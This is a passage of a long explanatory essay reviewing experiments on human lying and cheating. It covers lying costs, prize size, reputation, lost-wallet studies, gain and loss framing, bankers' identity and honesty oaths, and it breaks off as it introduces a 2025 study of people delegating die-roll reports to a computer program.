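As an alternative, Sotala describes decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. Sotala had come across it two days earlier and says he can't vouch for it. In this theory, a person's attention moves between the possible consequences of her options. Each thought adds weight to one option or another, and she acts when the balance reaches a threshold.

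Suppose the coin has landed tails and the woman is deciding whether to lie for the extra $5. At each moment she thinks either about the money, which moves her one step towards lying, or about the lie, which moves her one step towards honesty. She decides once she is three steps from where she began. If her thoughts run money, lie, lie, lie, lie, she ends up three steps towards honesty and reports tails. If they run money, lie, money, money, money, she reports heads.

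Let p be the chance that any one thought is about the lie, and n the number of steps she needs. The probability that she tells the truth is

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ⁿ].

With p at 0.6 and n at 3, she tells the truth 77% of the time, after an average of about eight thoughts. If she is in a hurry and acts on her first thought, this falls to 60%. If the decision seems important and she waits for a lead of five steps, it rises to 88%.

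Past experience can also change where she starts. If she begins one step towards lying, perhaps because she lied last time, her chance of telling the truth falls from 77% to 61% with a threshold of three steps, but only from 88% to 82% with a threshold of five, so habit matters less when she thinks for longer. A frame could have a similar effect. If the deduction wording makes her think about money more often, so that p drops to 0.45, she tells the truth only 35% of the time with a threshold of three.

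In the full theory, some thoughts count for more than others, recent thoughts can outweigh earlier ones, and people pay more attention to consequences as they get closer to acting. Attention to punishments rises more steeply than attention to rewards, so someone who planned to lie might lose her nerve as she goes to type the number.

If this woman flipped coins all afternoon, she would lie on some losing flips and not on others, with the same money at stake, so no fixed ranking of the two options predicts each choice. But the theory still assumes that how good or bad she finds each consequence stays the same throughout. Standard expected utility is the special case in which her attention does not fluctuate. Sotala regards the fixed values as a weakness because he thinks people's valuations of outcomes change too. As it stands, decision field theory is closer to the idea that she has a stable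 lying cost and sometimes overlooks it than to the claim that she has no lying cost.

One reader replied to Sotala that economists predict a good deal with much simpler utility models, such as that people buy less of a good when its price rises and that housing runs short when a government caps rents. Sotala agreed that the simple model can sometimes be useful. But successful predictions about markets are weak evidence that the buyers have utility functions. Becker pointed out in 1962 that people who chose at random from what they could afford would also buy less of a good when its price rose. Someone with $10 who buys a random amount of rice will buy 5 kilos on average at $1 a kilo, but only 2.5 kilos at $2 a kilo, because she can afford half as much.

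Ariely and colleagues think that even crime, Becker's own subject, may follow the pattern they found with the noise. Potential offenders can tell that a penalty has gone up but have little idea how to weigh its absolute level against the gains from an offence. They should therefore react to well-publicised increases in enforcement, while crime rates should differ much less between places with permanently different levels of enforcement. Ariely and colleagues report that studies find this pattern, and that the reaction to a sudden crackdown tends to fade. A stable utility function could also explain the fading if people at first overestimated their chances of getting caught and then corrected the estimate.

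## Do people cheat more when cheating pays more?

If a person's lying cost is a fixed sum of money, researchers can test for it without knowing how large the sum is. Someone with a lying cost of $3 lies for $5 but not for $2. Let F(x) be the share of people whose lying cost is below x dollars. When a lie earns x, and nothing else about the choice changes with x, those are the people who lie:

share who lie = F(x).

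A larger prize can tempt more people to lie, but it gives nobody a new reason to be honest, so the share who lie cannot fall as the prize grows.

If the share of people who lie stays level as the prize rises, few people may have lying costs in the range the experimenter tested. Suppose 30 in every 100 people would lie for a few cents, 60 would not lie even for $1,000, and the other 10 have costs in between. Raising the prize from $1 to $50 would then change the share very little, even though each person's cost is fixed.

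Alternatively, the cost may grow with the gain. Say the cost is c + kx, where k is the extra cost for each dollar the lie brings in. She lies if x is greater than c + kx, which means (1 − k)x is greater than c. With k at 0.5, a $10 prize tempts her only as much as a $5 prize would if her cost were fixed at c. With k at 1, no prize is large enough. For the share of liars to fall as the prize grows, some people's costs must at some point grow faster than the prize. A woman who would lie for $5 but not for $20 can have consistent preferences, but her lying cost isn't fixed.

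### Two types of people or many

In experiments published in 2005, Uri Gneezy varied the payoffs in a sender-receiver game. Senders lied more when they had more to gain, and less when the receiver had more to lose. Gneezy concluded that people weigh honesty against the consequences, and that some give honesty more weight than others do.

Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik replied in 2009 that his data would fit a much simpler population, in which half of people never lie and the other half lie whenever they prefer the outcome that lying brings. Suppose a lie would earn the sender $1 and cost the receiver $10. Many people would turn down that dollar even if they could get it without lying. If 40% would take it, and half of those are willing to lie, 20% lie. If the lie earns $10 instead, perhaps 90% would take the money, and 45% lie. Lying more than doubles only because more people want what it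 brings, even though nobody in this population weighs honesty against money.

In *Preferences for Truthfulness*, Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013) used an experiment in which lying had no victim. They asked 261 students in Zurich to play a chief executive announcing a firm's earnings. True earnings were 31 cents a share, but the market expected 35, and the instructions said that announcing 35 was within legal accounting limits. A computer played the market and accepted any announcement. Students still saw announcing 35 cents as dishonest, rating it −1.17 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.61 for announcing 31.

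Announcing 35 cents always earned 1.50 Swiss francs (about $1.30). Announcing the truth earned between 0.30 and 1.50 francs, and each student made the choice at all five prices:

| Francs lost by telling the truth | Share who told the truth | Share who lied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.30 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.60 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 23% | 77% |
| 1.20 | 21% | 79% |

If everyone either always lied for profit or never lied, the last four rows would be the same. They clearly differ, so some people's lying costs must fall between these prices. The right-hand column is close to a direct measurement of F(x), and it rises as it would if people had stable lying costs. The first row fits less well, because 18% of students lied for no money. Gibson and her co-authors allow for people with a negative lying cost, though some students may have wanted to report the number the market expected.

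The sums were tiny, and students who saw that the amount they gave up by being honest changed from one question to the next may have felt that the researchers expected them to respond. The researchers could also see each lie in the data, although the students collected their pay under anonymous codes. The table is therefore good evidence that people can trade honesty for money, but we can't use it to estimate reliably how much money it usually takes.

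Gibson and colleagues also argue that a person's aversion to lying varies with the amount at stake. Students answered nine questions about honesty in company reports, such as whether one should never sacrifice truthfulness, whatever the benefits. Those with higher scores told the truth more often, and increasing the money they would give up by doing so changed their choices less. In an appendix, Gibson and colleagues express this as a discount on money earned by lying. If a student with an average score doesn't discount it at all, one at the 75th percentile treats a franc earned by lying as worth about 79 centimes.

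These estimates imply that a student with an average score is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the lie earns about 40 centimes. For a student with the highest possible score, the lie would have to earn about 1.94 francs. Without the discount, that amount would be 72 centimes, so most of the difference between the two students comes from an aversion to lying that grows with the stake.

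A referee found another explanation for this result by simulating a population in which 90% of people had a fixed lying cost and followed it exactly, while the other 10% made mistakes. The study's statistical method could make costs in such a population appear to grow with the stake when they didn't. Gibson and colleagues reply that their more flexible model is still the safer choice when people make such errors. Their model may be safer, but that doesn't settle whether the costs really grow. The evidence against two fixed types is much stronger because it comes directly from the shares in the table.

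### Stakes across hundreds of experiments

In most other experiments, the size of the prize seems to matter less. Across the sender-receiver games that Gerlach and colleagues pooled, lying rose by about one percentage point for each extra dollar a lie could earn and fell by about one point for each extra dollar it could cost the receiver. In coin-flip tasks, lying rose by about half a point for each extra dollar of gain. They found no clear relationship in die-roll or matrix tasks, which matches the flat response in Abeler and colleagues' pooled data.

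Data Colada objects to averages of this kind because the studies behind them differ in too many ways. It mainly criticizes the finding that 52% of people lie in die-roll tasks but only 30% in coin-flip tasks. Of the 163 coin-flip results, 48 came from one paper, in which people in 16 countries got a chocolate if they reported the winning side. Only 18% lied, perhaps because few wanted the chocolate. Counting that paper as one result would raise the coin-flip figure from 30% to 35%.

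Another study appeared in the data as one in which everybody lied. Its participants had chosen between a game in which they could cheat and one that paid twice as much but made cheating impossible. Anyone who picked the first game presumably planned to cheat, and just under half did so. Gerlach and colleagues accepted that this study didn't belong and corrected two coding errors. With these and other adjustments, they still found a gap of 20 percentage points between the two tasks. (Data Colada also notes that the dataset contains 558 experiments, not the 565 given in the abstract.)

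Correcting individual studies leaves the broader objection unanswered. If coin-flip experiments happen to offer smaller prizes or recruit more honest people than die-roll experiments, we can't learn much about the effect of using a coin instead of a die from the gap between their averages. Estimates of how an extra dollar affects cheating have the same problem.

Gerlach and colleagues found 33 studies that each randomly assigned people to a high or low prize. Larger prizes increased lying in the sender-receiver games but had no detectable effect in the other three tasks, including the coin flips. Even in the sender-receiver games, raising the prize by more, whether in dollars or as a multiple, did not predict a larger increase in lying. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that something besides the size of the prize is involved.

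A larger prize may matter most to people who have noticed that they can lie. In a sender-receiver game, the false message is one of the listed options, as the false announcement was for the students in Zurich. In a die-roll task, participants have to think of lying themselves. Someone who never thinks of it will report a 2 truthfully whether a 6 pays $6 or $60. This would explain why stakes matter in some tasks and not others, although a large prize might itself lead people to think of lying. Experimenters could test the explanation by telling a random half of die-rollers that nobody will check their reports, and varying the prize in both halves.

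### The fear of exposure

In his 2012 book *The (Honest) Truth about Dishonesty*, Dan Ariely argued that small, steady amounts of cheating contradict Becker's model of rational crime. Yaniv and Siniver (2016), in *The (honest) truth about rational dishonesty*, reply that Becker's model does not predict how the level of crime responds to the gain. In their extended version, a larger gain can lead a rational offender to commit fewer crimes. An income effect, for example, would produce this result, since a thief who needs $1,000 has to steal ten times at $100 per theft but only twice at $500.

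This defence concerns how many offences a person commits, so it applies more naturally to overclaimed puzzles than to a single coin flip. But an income effect is hard to believe even for puzzles. In the experiment by Mazar and colleagues, students overclaimed by an average of 2.8 puzzles at 50 cents each, or $1.40, so few of them can have stopped because they had enough money.

Yaniv and Siniver's other argument is more persuasive. They gave people a chance to cheat in what they describe as a perfectly safe environment, and many cheated by a large amount. The modest cheating in Ariely's experiments may therefore have come from a fear of being caught, even though he considered the risk negligible. But people took no more when they could pay themselves from a jar of money or returned unclaimed coins untraceably than they did in less private versions of the same tasks.

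In 2017, Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy reported that larger payoffs increased lying once participants had no reason to worry about exposure. A larger prize makes a lie more tempting, but it may also make exposure more frightening. When lying does not rise with the prize, these two effects may be offsetting each other.

A reputation cost explains this only if it grows with the prize. Take the invented population from earlier, whose lying costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10 and who would each lose $4 if everyone were certain they had lied. They flip a fair coin in private, and losers can lie to get the prize. At a prize of $5, 39% of losers lie. The table shows what happens when the prize doubles:

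| Prize | Lying cost | Reputation cost | Share of losers who lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | As before | As before | 39% |
| $10 | As before | As before | 82% |
| $10 | As before | Doubles | 68% |
| $10 | Doubles | Doubles | 39% |

In the second row, suspicion reduces lying a little, since a claim to have won becomes less believable as more losers lie. Without any reputation cost, the share who lie would rise from 50% to 100%. But a fixed reputation cost is far from enough to keep the share constant. If the prize only doubled and the lying cost stayed the same, the reputation cost would have to rise from $4 to about $22 to keep lying at 39%.

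These figures depend on lying costs being evenly spread. If few people have costs between $5 and $10, a much smaller increase in the reputation cost would be enough. The flat results from dice and puzzles probably reflect a mixture of unevenly spread lying costs, a rising reputation cost, and people who never thought of lying. Kajackaite and Gneezy's result suggests that fear of exposure plays a part.

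### When larger prizes go with more honesty

If people lie less when lying pays more, that is harder to reconcile with a fixed cost of lying than if they lie equally often. In *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021) had 560 people in Rennes play 20 rounds of a game in which they clicked on a box to reveal a number from 1 to 6 and then reported a number. Reports paid 10 to 60 cents, €1 to €6, or €4 to €24, depending on the group. The researchers could see the true number, but they promised participants anonymity and told them that mistakes would carry no penalty.

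People lied in 32.5% of rounds at the lowest payoffs and 31.6% at the middle ones, but in only 20% at the highest. The drop was similar among participants who learned after each round how many others in their group had reported truthfully. At the highest payoffs, 48% of people never lied, compared with 36% at the lowest.

Yet within each group, people lied more when they had more to gain. Those who saw a 1 were about 30 percentage points more likely to lie than those who saw a 5. Together, these results imply that people who saw a 1 at the lowest payoffs, and could gain 50 cents by lying, lied more often than people who saw a 5 at the highest payoffs, and could gain €4. A fixed sum of money can't represent the aversion to lying of people who behave this way.

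A fixed dislike of lying could still fit the evidence if people value each extra euro less as their payment grows. Multiplying every payment by 40 also raises what honest people earn. If utility is the logarithm of the payment, going from €4 to €24 is worth as much as going from 10 to 60 cents, because both multiply the payment by six. If utility flattens even faster, lying becomes less attractive at the higher payments. But participants also have money outside the laboratory, so they have little reason to value €20 in this way. Such a utility function would also usually make people averse to risk, and Le Maux and colleagues found no link between risk aversion and lying.

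A fixed reputation cost doesn't explain the result either. The researchers could identify every lie at every payoff, so in the linear model a liar bears the full reputation cost whether the lie earns 50 cents or €20. To explain the result, that cost would have to grow with the payoff, perhaps because people would think worse of someone who lied for €20. Le Maux and colleagues favour an explanation in which the lying cost itself grows. They also mention gratitude and concern for the experimenter's budget, and say they cannot separate these explanations.

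The best-known evidence that money can increase honesty comes from an experiment with "lost" wallets. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019, *Civic honesty around the globe*) had research assistants hand in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 40 countries. The assistant told an employee that the wallet had been found nearby, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

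Employees contacted the owner for 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. They reported wallets with money more often in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. Reporting rates there were 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Only 18% of a sample of the American public and 29% of a sample of leading academic economists predicted that reporting would rise with the amount of money.

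Cohn and colleagues checked several self-interested reasons why people might return fuller wallets more often. Security cameras, bystanders and stricter state laws on lost property did not account for the pattern. Employees weren't keeping the cash either, since the wallets the researchers collected still held over 98% of the money. In surveys, people did not expect a bigger reward for returning a fuller wallet.

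Their own explanation combines concern for the owner with a dislike of feeling like a thief. In a simple version, an employee reports a wallet if

a(m + v) + t(m) > m + e,

where m is the money inside, v is what the other contents are worth to the owner, a is how much she cares about a dollar of the owner's relative to one of her own, t(m) is how bad it would feel to steal m, and e is the effort of writing an email. Suppose a is 0.3. An extra $10 in the wallet adds $3 to her concern for the owner and $10 to the temptation. Unless feeling like a thief becomes at least $7 worse, the money makes her less likely to report the wallet.

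There is some evidence that people return wallets both because they care about the owner and because they don't want to feel like thieves. Including a key, which is useful only to the owner, raised the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points. In surveys, people said that not returning a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but the key made no reliable difference to that feeling.

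However, employees who don't report a wallet may not be tempted by the money. Some may put it in a drawer and forget about it. For them, m drops off the right-hand side of the inequality, and they weigh only helping the owner against the effort of sending an email. More money then makes reporting more likely even if t(m) is zero. About 60% of wallets without money also went unreported, though there was hardly anything in them to steal, so effort or forgetfulness must explain much of the non-reporting. Employees who did nothing also made no false statement, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the cost of lying than the one in Rennes.

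The averages may also hide opposite reactions. Research by Benjamin Hilbig and Isabel Thielmann in 2017 suggests that some people ignore the size of the prize, others lie more as it rises, and a third group lies less. Average lying could therefore stay flat because the last two groups offset each other, and a small change in who takes part could make it rise or fall with the prize.

A stable utility function can account for all three groups if each person's lying cost, c(x), depends on the gain x instead of being fixed. But if every person can have a different curve, the model could fit almost any results. Researchers can test it by estimating a person's curve from her choices at a few prizes, then predicting what she will do at a new prize.

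## Does wording or setting change how much people cheat?

Raising the prize for a lie changes the choice a person faces, so even someone with fixed preferences may respond to it. Describing the same payment as a bonus or as a deduction is a stricter test of whether framing changes preferences, because someone who cares only about their final payment, honesty and reputation should make the same choice both times.

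Loss aversion could make her choose differently in the two versions. Suppose she judges money by how far it leaves her above or below her starting point, and a dollar lost counts λ times as much as a dollar gained. In the bonus version she starts with $5, and lying gains her another $5. In the deduction version she starts with $10, and lying saves her from losing $5. If she needs a gain of more than c dollars to be willing to lie, she lies for the bonus when 5 > c, and lies to avoid the deduction when 5λ > c. If λ is 2 and c is 7, she is honest in the bonus version and lies in the deduction version.

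The deduction wording therefore works like a larger prize. If F(x) is again the share of people with lying costs below x dollars, the share who lie rises from F(5) to F(5λ). The prediction is less certain than it looks, because larger prizes had no detectable effect in the die-roll, coin-flip and matrix tasks that Gerlach and colleagues pooled. If doubling the prize doesn't tempt more people to lie, loss aversion that makes the same money feel twice as important shouldn't either.

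There are other reasons to expect framing to affect cheating. Zeif and Yechiam (2025), in *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, note that people tend to take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and cheating may feel risky. People also seem to concentrate harder when they can lose something, and may then want so much to succeed that they cheat. This second explanation applies to puzzles, where effort helps, but not to dice rolls.

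### Experiments in which losses increased cheating

In *Bounded Ethicality*, Kern and Chugh (2009) made an early claim that wording affects how much people cheat. In one of three experiments, participants were more likely to favour gathering insider information when they read about a potential loss than about a potential gain. But the choice was hypothetical, so nobody gave up money to be honest.

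In *Cheating and Loss Aversion*, Grolleau, Kocher and Sutan (2016) gave 600 people the matrix task for real money, using a gain frame for some and a loss frame for others. Only some participants marked their own work, and they cheated in both frames, but far more in the loss frame.

A working paper by Grolleau, Kocher and Sutan (2014) describes the method and gives averages for an earlier sample of 259 people in Dijon. Each of the 20 puzzles was worth €1.50. In the gain frame, the experimenter paid people at the end. In the loss frame, she gave them €30 in cash at the start, and they handed back whatever they hadn't earned. People who marked their own work shredded their worksheets before reporting a score.

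| | Average score when the experimenter checked | Average self-reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the end | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Paid €30 in advance | 4.0 | 9.6 |

Paying people in advance did not change how many puzzles they actually solved, but it raised the average overclaim from 1.5 puzzles to 5.6. Among people who marked their own work, the difference between the frames was large (Cohen's d of about 0.75).

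However, the frames differed in more than wording. Someone in the loss frame who solved four puzzles had to count out €24 and give it back to the experimenter, while someone in the gain frame only had to not ask for it. Zeif and Yechiam also point out that everyone in a room was in the same condition. Neighbours' scores were strongly correlated (0.53 among self-markers in the loss frame), so students may have copied each other's cheating. If they did, the 600 participants provide much less evidence than 600 independent decisions would.

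Stefan Schindler and Stefan Pfattheicher used much smaller sums and found that people cheated more when outcomes were framed as losses. Huynh (2020), in *Replication*, summarises their two experiments, published in 2017. In the first, 86 people rolled a die repeatedly. They either gained 10 cents for each 4 or started with €7.50 and lost 10 cents for each roll that wasn't a 4. In the second, 300 online workers flipped a coin either to win or to keep a 50-cent bonus.

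In Huynh's own experiment, 149 students in Ho Chi Minh City flipped a coin under a cup. When no money was involved, exactly half reported heads. When heads earned 5,000 dong (about 20 US cents), 21 of 46 students reported it. When students received the money first and had to return it if they got tails, 38 of 49 reported heads. By the formula for coin flips, about 55% of the students in that group who got tails lied, while those who could only gain showed no sign of lying.

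With groups this small, the two paid versions had to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The coin-flip formula doubles this difference, so the share of losers who lie had to differ by about 40 points. Small experiments therefore produce significant results only when the estimated effect is very large, whatever the size of the true effect. If journals prefer significant results, the published estimates will be too large on average. Zeif and Yechiam suspect this happened here, because loss aversion was so well known that researchers expected to find it.

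### Losing something one expected to get

A person can also feel the loss of money she expected but never held. In *Loss aversion and lying behavior*, Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2019) model this by measuring gains and losses against the average payoff a person can expect before the draw. If a bad outcome is unlikely, she expects to do well, so reporting it honestly feels like a large loss.

In their experiment, 978 online workers predicted a coin toss in their heads, tossed the coin, and did this three times. They then reported how many predictions were right. Depending on the group, they needed one, two or three correct predictions to earn $2, and otherwise earned nothing. Let E be the expected payoff. In a simple version of the model, lying is worth

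(2 − E) + λE,

because it turns a loss of E into a gain of 2 − E. The fourth column below gives this value for λ = 2.

| Correct predictions needed | Chance of earning nothing | Expected payoff | Value of lying | Share of losers who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | $1.75 | $3.75 | 76% |
| 2 | 50% | $1.00 | $3.00 | 66% |
| 3 | 87.5% | $0.25 | $2.25 | 44% |

Without loss aversion, λ is 1 and lying is worth $2 in every row. The results are in the direction loss aversion predicts. But a reputation cost predicts the same, because wins look less suspicious when they are common, as in the similar experiment by Abeler and colleagues. Garbarino and colleagues made their experiment anonymous on both sides to reduce concerns about reputation. They also reanalysed 81 earlier studies and found that the odds of a bad outcome mattered about as much when participants were easy to identify as when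 they were not. This makes it less likely that reputation is the whole explanation.

But the size of the lie needed also changed. A loser who needed one correct prediction had got none right, so she had to add only one to her true score. A loser who needed three had got two, one or none right, and had to add about 1.7 on average. People lied most often when a small lie was enough, so a reluctance to lie that grows with the size of the lie could also explain the pattern.

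The groups faced different odds, so this is not a framing effect. A person with a stable utility function can respond to odds if she cares about how her payment compares with what she expected. The experiment is better evidence that expectations may matter than that wording does.

### Mixed results and cash in hand

Later experiments tested when losses affect cheating. Cannito, Palumbo and Sacco (2023), in *Measure for measure*, gave 244 students the matrix task with a maximum reward of €2 or €20, in a gain or loss frame. Half saw the money in a box beforehand. The students thought they had shredded their worksheets, but the researchers had altered the shredder so they could compare each student's real score with the reported one.

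Overall, the frame made no difference (p = 0.99). Among students who saw €20 in the box, the loss frame increased overclaiming by about 1.9 puzzles. Among those who had only heard about €2, it reduced overclaiming by the same amount. The frame had no reliable effect in the other two combinations.

The results fit the idea that people are loss averse about larger sums but may care more about gains when the sums are tiny. However, seeing the money seemed to matter as much as the amount. Each of the eight groups also had only about 30 students, and effects that appear in some small groups and reverse in others are particularly likely to be due to chance.

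Evidence on cash also conflicts. In the experiments in Dijon and Ho Chi Minh City, people who held the money before reporting cheated a great deal. But Charness, Blanco-Jimenez and colleagues (2018), in *Cheating, incentives, and money manipulation*, found that people cheated less when they handled the possible earnings themselves, particularly in the loss frame, where they reported about the same numbers as people who had no reason to cheat. When participants received their earnings in a sealed envelope, the frame made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that people may have felt trusted when they handled the money. Holding cash in advance could therefore make people feel either that the money is already theirs or that the experimenter trusts them.

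Frames might affect how big a lie people tell rather than whether they lie. Steinel, Valtcheva and colleagues (2022), in *(Dis)honesty in the face of uncertain gains or losses*, had participants roll a die and report the result, which set their chance of getting €6. If they reported a 4, for example, four of the six balls in a bowl were winning ones. Reporting a 6 guaranteed the money, while reporting a 5 left a one-in-six chance of not getting it.

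In the main study, with 240 people, those trying to keep €6 tended to lie by reporting a 6, while those trying to win it told more modest lies. The first of three preliminary studies found no significant overall lying in either frame, although 25% of people in its gain frame reported a 5, compared with an expected 17%. People might find it easier to excuse a lie that leaves the outcome partly to chance, and the threat of a loss might weaken this restraint. Similarly, in Zeif and Yechiam's first study, people whose reports leaned in the profitable direction leaned further in the loss frame, but the difference disappeared when they repeated the study.

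### Seven experiments with 3,803 people

Zeif and Yechiam studied when loss frames increase cheating. They randomly assigned American online workers to a gain or loss frame with the same final payments.

In the first two studies, people pressed the random-number button on their computer's calculator four times and reported the numbers, each between 0 and 1. The average determined their bonus or deduction. In the third, they reported only whether the average was above 0.5, and saying yes earned them $1 or saved them from losing $1. The fourth and fifth used reasoning puzzles that participants marked themselves. In the sixth, they had to give the average life expectancy in Africa without looking it up, and the researchers counted answers that matched the top search results. The seventh repeated the third with $0.20 or $5 at stake.

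| Study | People in the two frames | Measure | Gain frame | Loss frame | Cheating overall (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random numbers | 400 | Average shift in the profitable direction | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.14 |
| 2. Repeat of study 1 | 400 | Average shift in the profitable direction | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.25 |
| 3. Above or below 0.5 | 402 | Reported the profitable result | 58.7% | 63.2% | 0.22 |
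| 4. Six puzzles | 400 | Average reported score | 4.10 | 4.05 | 0.30 |
| 5. Fifteen puzzles in two minutes | 391 | Average reported score | 6.05 | 5.98 | 1.18 |
| 6. Forbidden search | 400 | Gave a search-engine answer | 16.0% | 16.5% | Not estimated |
| 7. Above or below 0.5, for $0.20 | 800 with the next row | Reported the profitable result | 60.4% | 64.5% | 0.25 for both stakes |
| 7. Above or below 0.5, for $5 | | Reported the profitable result | 62.2% | 66.3% | |

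The remaining participants, 201 in the fourth study and 409 in the fifth, did the puzzles in a way that let the researchers check their scores. People cheated in all six studies that allowed an overall estimate, but no study found that the frame significantly changed the overall amount of cheating. The pooled effect was a Cohen's d of 0.004 (95% confidence interval about −0.06 to 0.07), and results varied between studies no more than expected by chance.

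The fifth study is the closest to the experiment by Grolleau and colleagues. Participants knew from the start whether they would gain or lose money, had little time to solve the puzzles, and could earn up to $7.50. Those whose answers the researchers checked got an average of 1.9 right, while those who marked their own claimed 6.0. Even if some of this gap came from generous marking, there was plenty of apparent cheating for the frame to influence, yet it had almost no effect.

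The seventh study also fits the idea that a loss frame works like a larger prize. Multiplying the stake by 25 raised reports of the profitable result by only about two percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. If so few people would lie for $5 but not for $0.20, a loss frame that doubled the weight they put on the money would barely change the number of liars. Finding no effect of wording in this task is therefore weak evidence about whether people are loss averse, but good evidence that wording has little effect on how often they cheat for such sums.

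The second study tested loss aversion more directly. After reporting their numbers, participants could accept a bet with equal chances of winning or losing the amount they had reported. Someone who gives losses much more weight than gains should refuse, but 80% accepted. Those who refused had cheated slightly more in both frames, so their behaviour doesn't support the claim that loss aversion makes people cheat more to avoid losses than to make gains.

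The pooled estimate may still hide a small effect. In the first two studies, people in the loss frame had to report low numbers to keep their money, which some may have found confusing. The third and seventh studies avoided this problem, and in all three of their comparisons the share of people reporting the profitable result was about four percentage points higher in the loss frame. Together, these comparisons suggest that about 29% of losers lied to avoid a loss and 21% lied to make a gain. This is weak evidence, because a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the wording had no effect. To detect a real difference of this size reliably, researchers would need about 2,000 people in each frame.

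Zeif and Yechiam acknowledge several limits. They did not check whether participants considered the two versions equivalent, and they did not repeat the French experiment exactly. Their participants worked online, never held cash, and could earn less in total than the French students, though the hourly pay was similar. In the loss frame, participants started with money they had not earned, and people may be less upset about losing a windfall.

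In *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (Reis, Pfister and Foerster, 2022), people who could lie to protect money they had worked for did not lie more than people who could lie for a gain. When participants had little else to keep in mind, they lied more for gains than to protect money.

Leisge, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Framing effects and social context as determinants of dishonest behavior*, also found no effect of the frame. They tested each of 238 people in both frames, which reduces the noise from differences between people, though participants may have tried to be consistent across frames. People who took part online cheated more than those who took part in person. But the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the online group included more women and more older people, so the setting may not have caused the difference.

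Research on loss frames and honest work shows a similar pattern. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* pools studies in which workers could either earn a bonus or lose one they already had. The loss frame raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments but by only 0.02 in field experiments, so an effect found in the laboratory may not carry over to ordinary jobs.

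Framing could matter more for larger sums. Steinel and colleagues cite studies in which people cheat more on their taxes to avoid owing money than to get a refund. Many of these studies use imaginary tax returns, but in 2018 Alex Rees-Jones found signs of loss aversion in real American ones. People who would otherwise have owed money when they filed seemed to try harder to reduce their tax. However, finding money to pay a bill can be harder than waiting for a refund, so the two situations differ in more than wording. Tax returns also don't show whether a person lied or looked harder for legal deductions.

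### Reminders of who one is

The wording of an experiment can also change how people think about themselves. In 2014, Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal reported an experiment with 128 employees of a large international bank. Some answered questions about their job, while others answered questions about everyday matters such as watching television. Then they all flipped a coin ten times in private and could earn about $20 for each winning result.

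Bankers who had answered everyday questions reported winning 51.6% of their flips, close to what honest people would report. Those who had thought about their job reported winning 58.2%. By the coin-flip formula, the first group lied on 3% of losing flips and the second group on 16%. People who worked in other industries did not become less honest when they thought about their jobs. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal concluded that the culture of banking encouraged dishonesty.

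Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the test with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. They reported in 2019 that reminding these bankers of their profession did not significantly increase dishonesty. The researchers suggest that banks may differ in culture, but the first result may also have been partly due to chance. The theory allows a reminder of one's profession to make people more honest in one bank and less honest in another, so it needs a separate measure of each bank's culture to make a testable prediction.

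If the original effect is real, it could still work through beliefs. An employee who thinks about work may remember that colleagues bend the rules, and so expect less disapproval if she does too. The stock index in St. Gallen changed neither reports nor expectations, but it was probably a weaker reminder than a series of questions about a person's job.

A smaller change in wording seemed to have a larger effect in experiments that Christopher Bryan, Gabrielle Adams and Benoît Monin published in 2013. They asked some people not to cheat and others not to be cheaters. People who read "cheat" claimed more money than those who read "cheater". The "cheater" group showed no sign of cheating. The researchers proposed that the word "cheater" makes people see a single act as evidence of what kind of person they are.

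Self-concept maintenance predicts this result, because a lie should damage a person's self-image more when it makes her a cheater. But the word may also carry information, even though the payments are the same. An experimenter who asks someone not to be a cheater may seem to disapprove more strongly than one who asks her not to cheat. Many small studies in this field have failed to replicate, so it would also take a large experiment with a plan fixed in advance to show that changing one word can eliminate cheating.

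### Promises to be honest

An honesty oath asks people to promise to be truthful before they have a chance to cheat. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (2023) tested whether promising helps at all, whereas the signature studies compared two places to sign. In one task, people privately chose one of six shapes, then saw how much each shape was worth and reported which they had chosen. They could claim the most valuable shape with no risk of being caught. Oaths reduced dishonesty, but a commitment to another person did not.

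In a much larger test published in 2025, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues compared 21 oaths, which researchers in the field had proposed and selected, with no oath. The 21,506 participants in Britain and the United States played a game in which they could keep more money by under-declaring their income for tax.

Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of tax that people paid, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The most effective one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 may have had effects too small to detect reliably with about 1,000 people per oath.

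These results are much stronger evidence than the 2008 honour-code experiment, but in both cases anyone who cheats also breaks a promise. Suppose the woman with the coin would need more than $4 to tell a lie, and another $3 if lying also meant breaking a promise. Offered $5, she lies if she has promised nothing and tells the truth if she has taken an oath, though neither amount has changed.

The wording of the oath seems to matter, since some oaths worked better than others. But different wordings can commit a person to different things, so they aren't just two descriptions of the same choice. A promise to "report every dollar of income" makes it harder to excuse a small omission than a promise to "be honest" does. Oaths may also work by making people think about honesty. An experiment could separate this effect from the effect of making a promise by asking some participants only to read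 an oath and others to read and sign it.

### Letting a machine tell the lie

Some of the largest changes in cheating occur when people don't have to make the false report themselves. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, participants were paid according to reported die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others told a computer program how to report for them.

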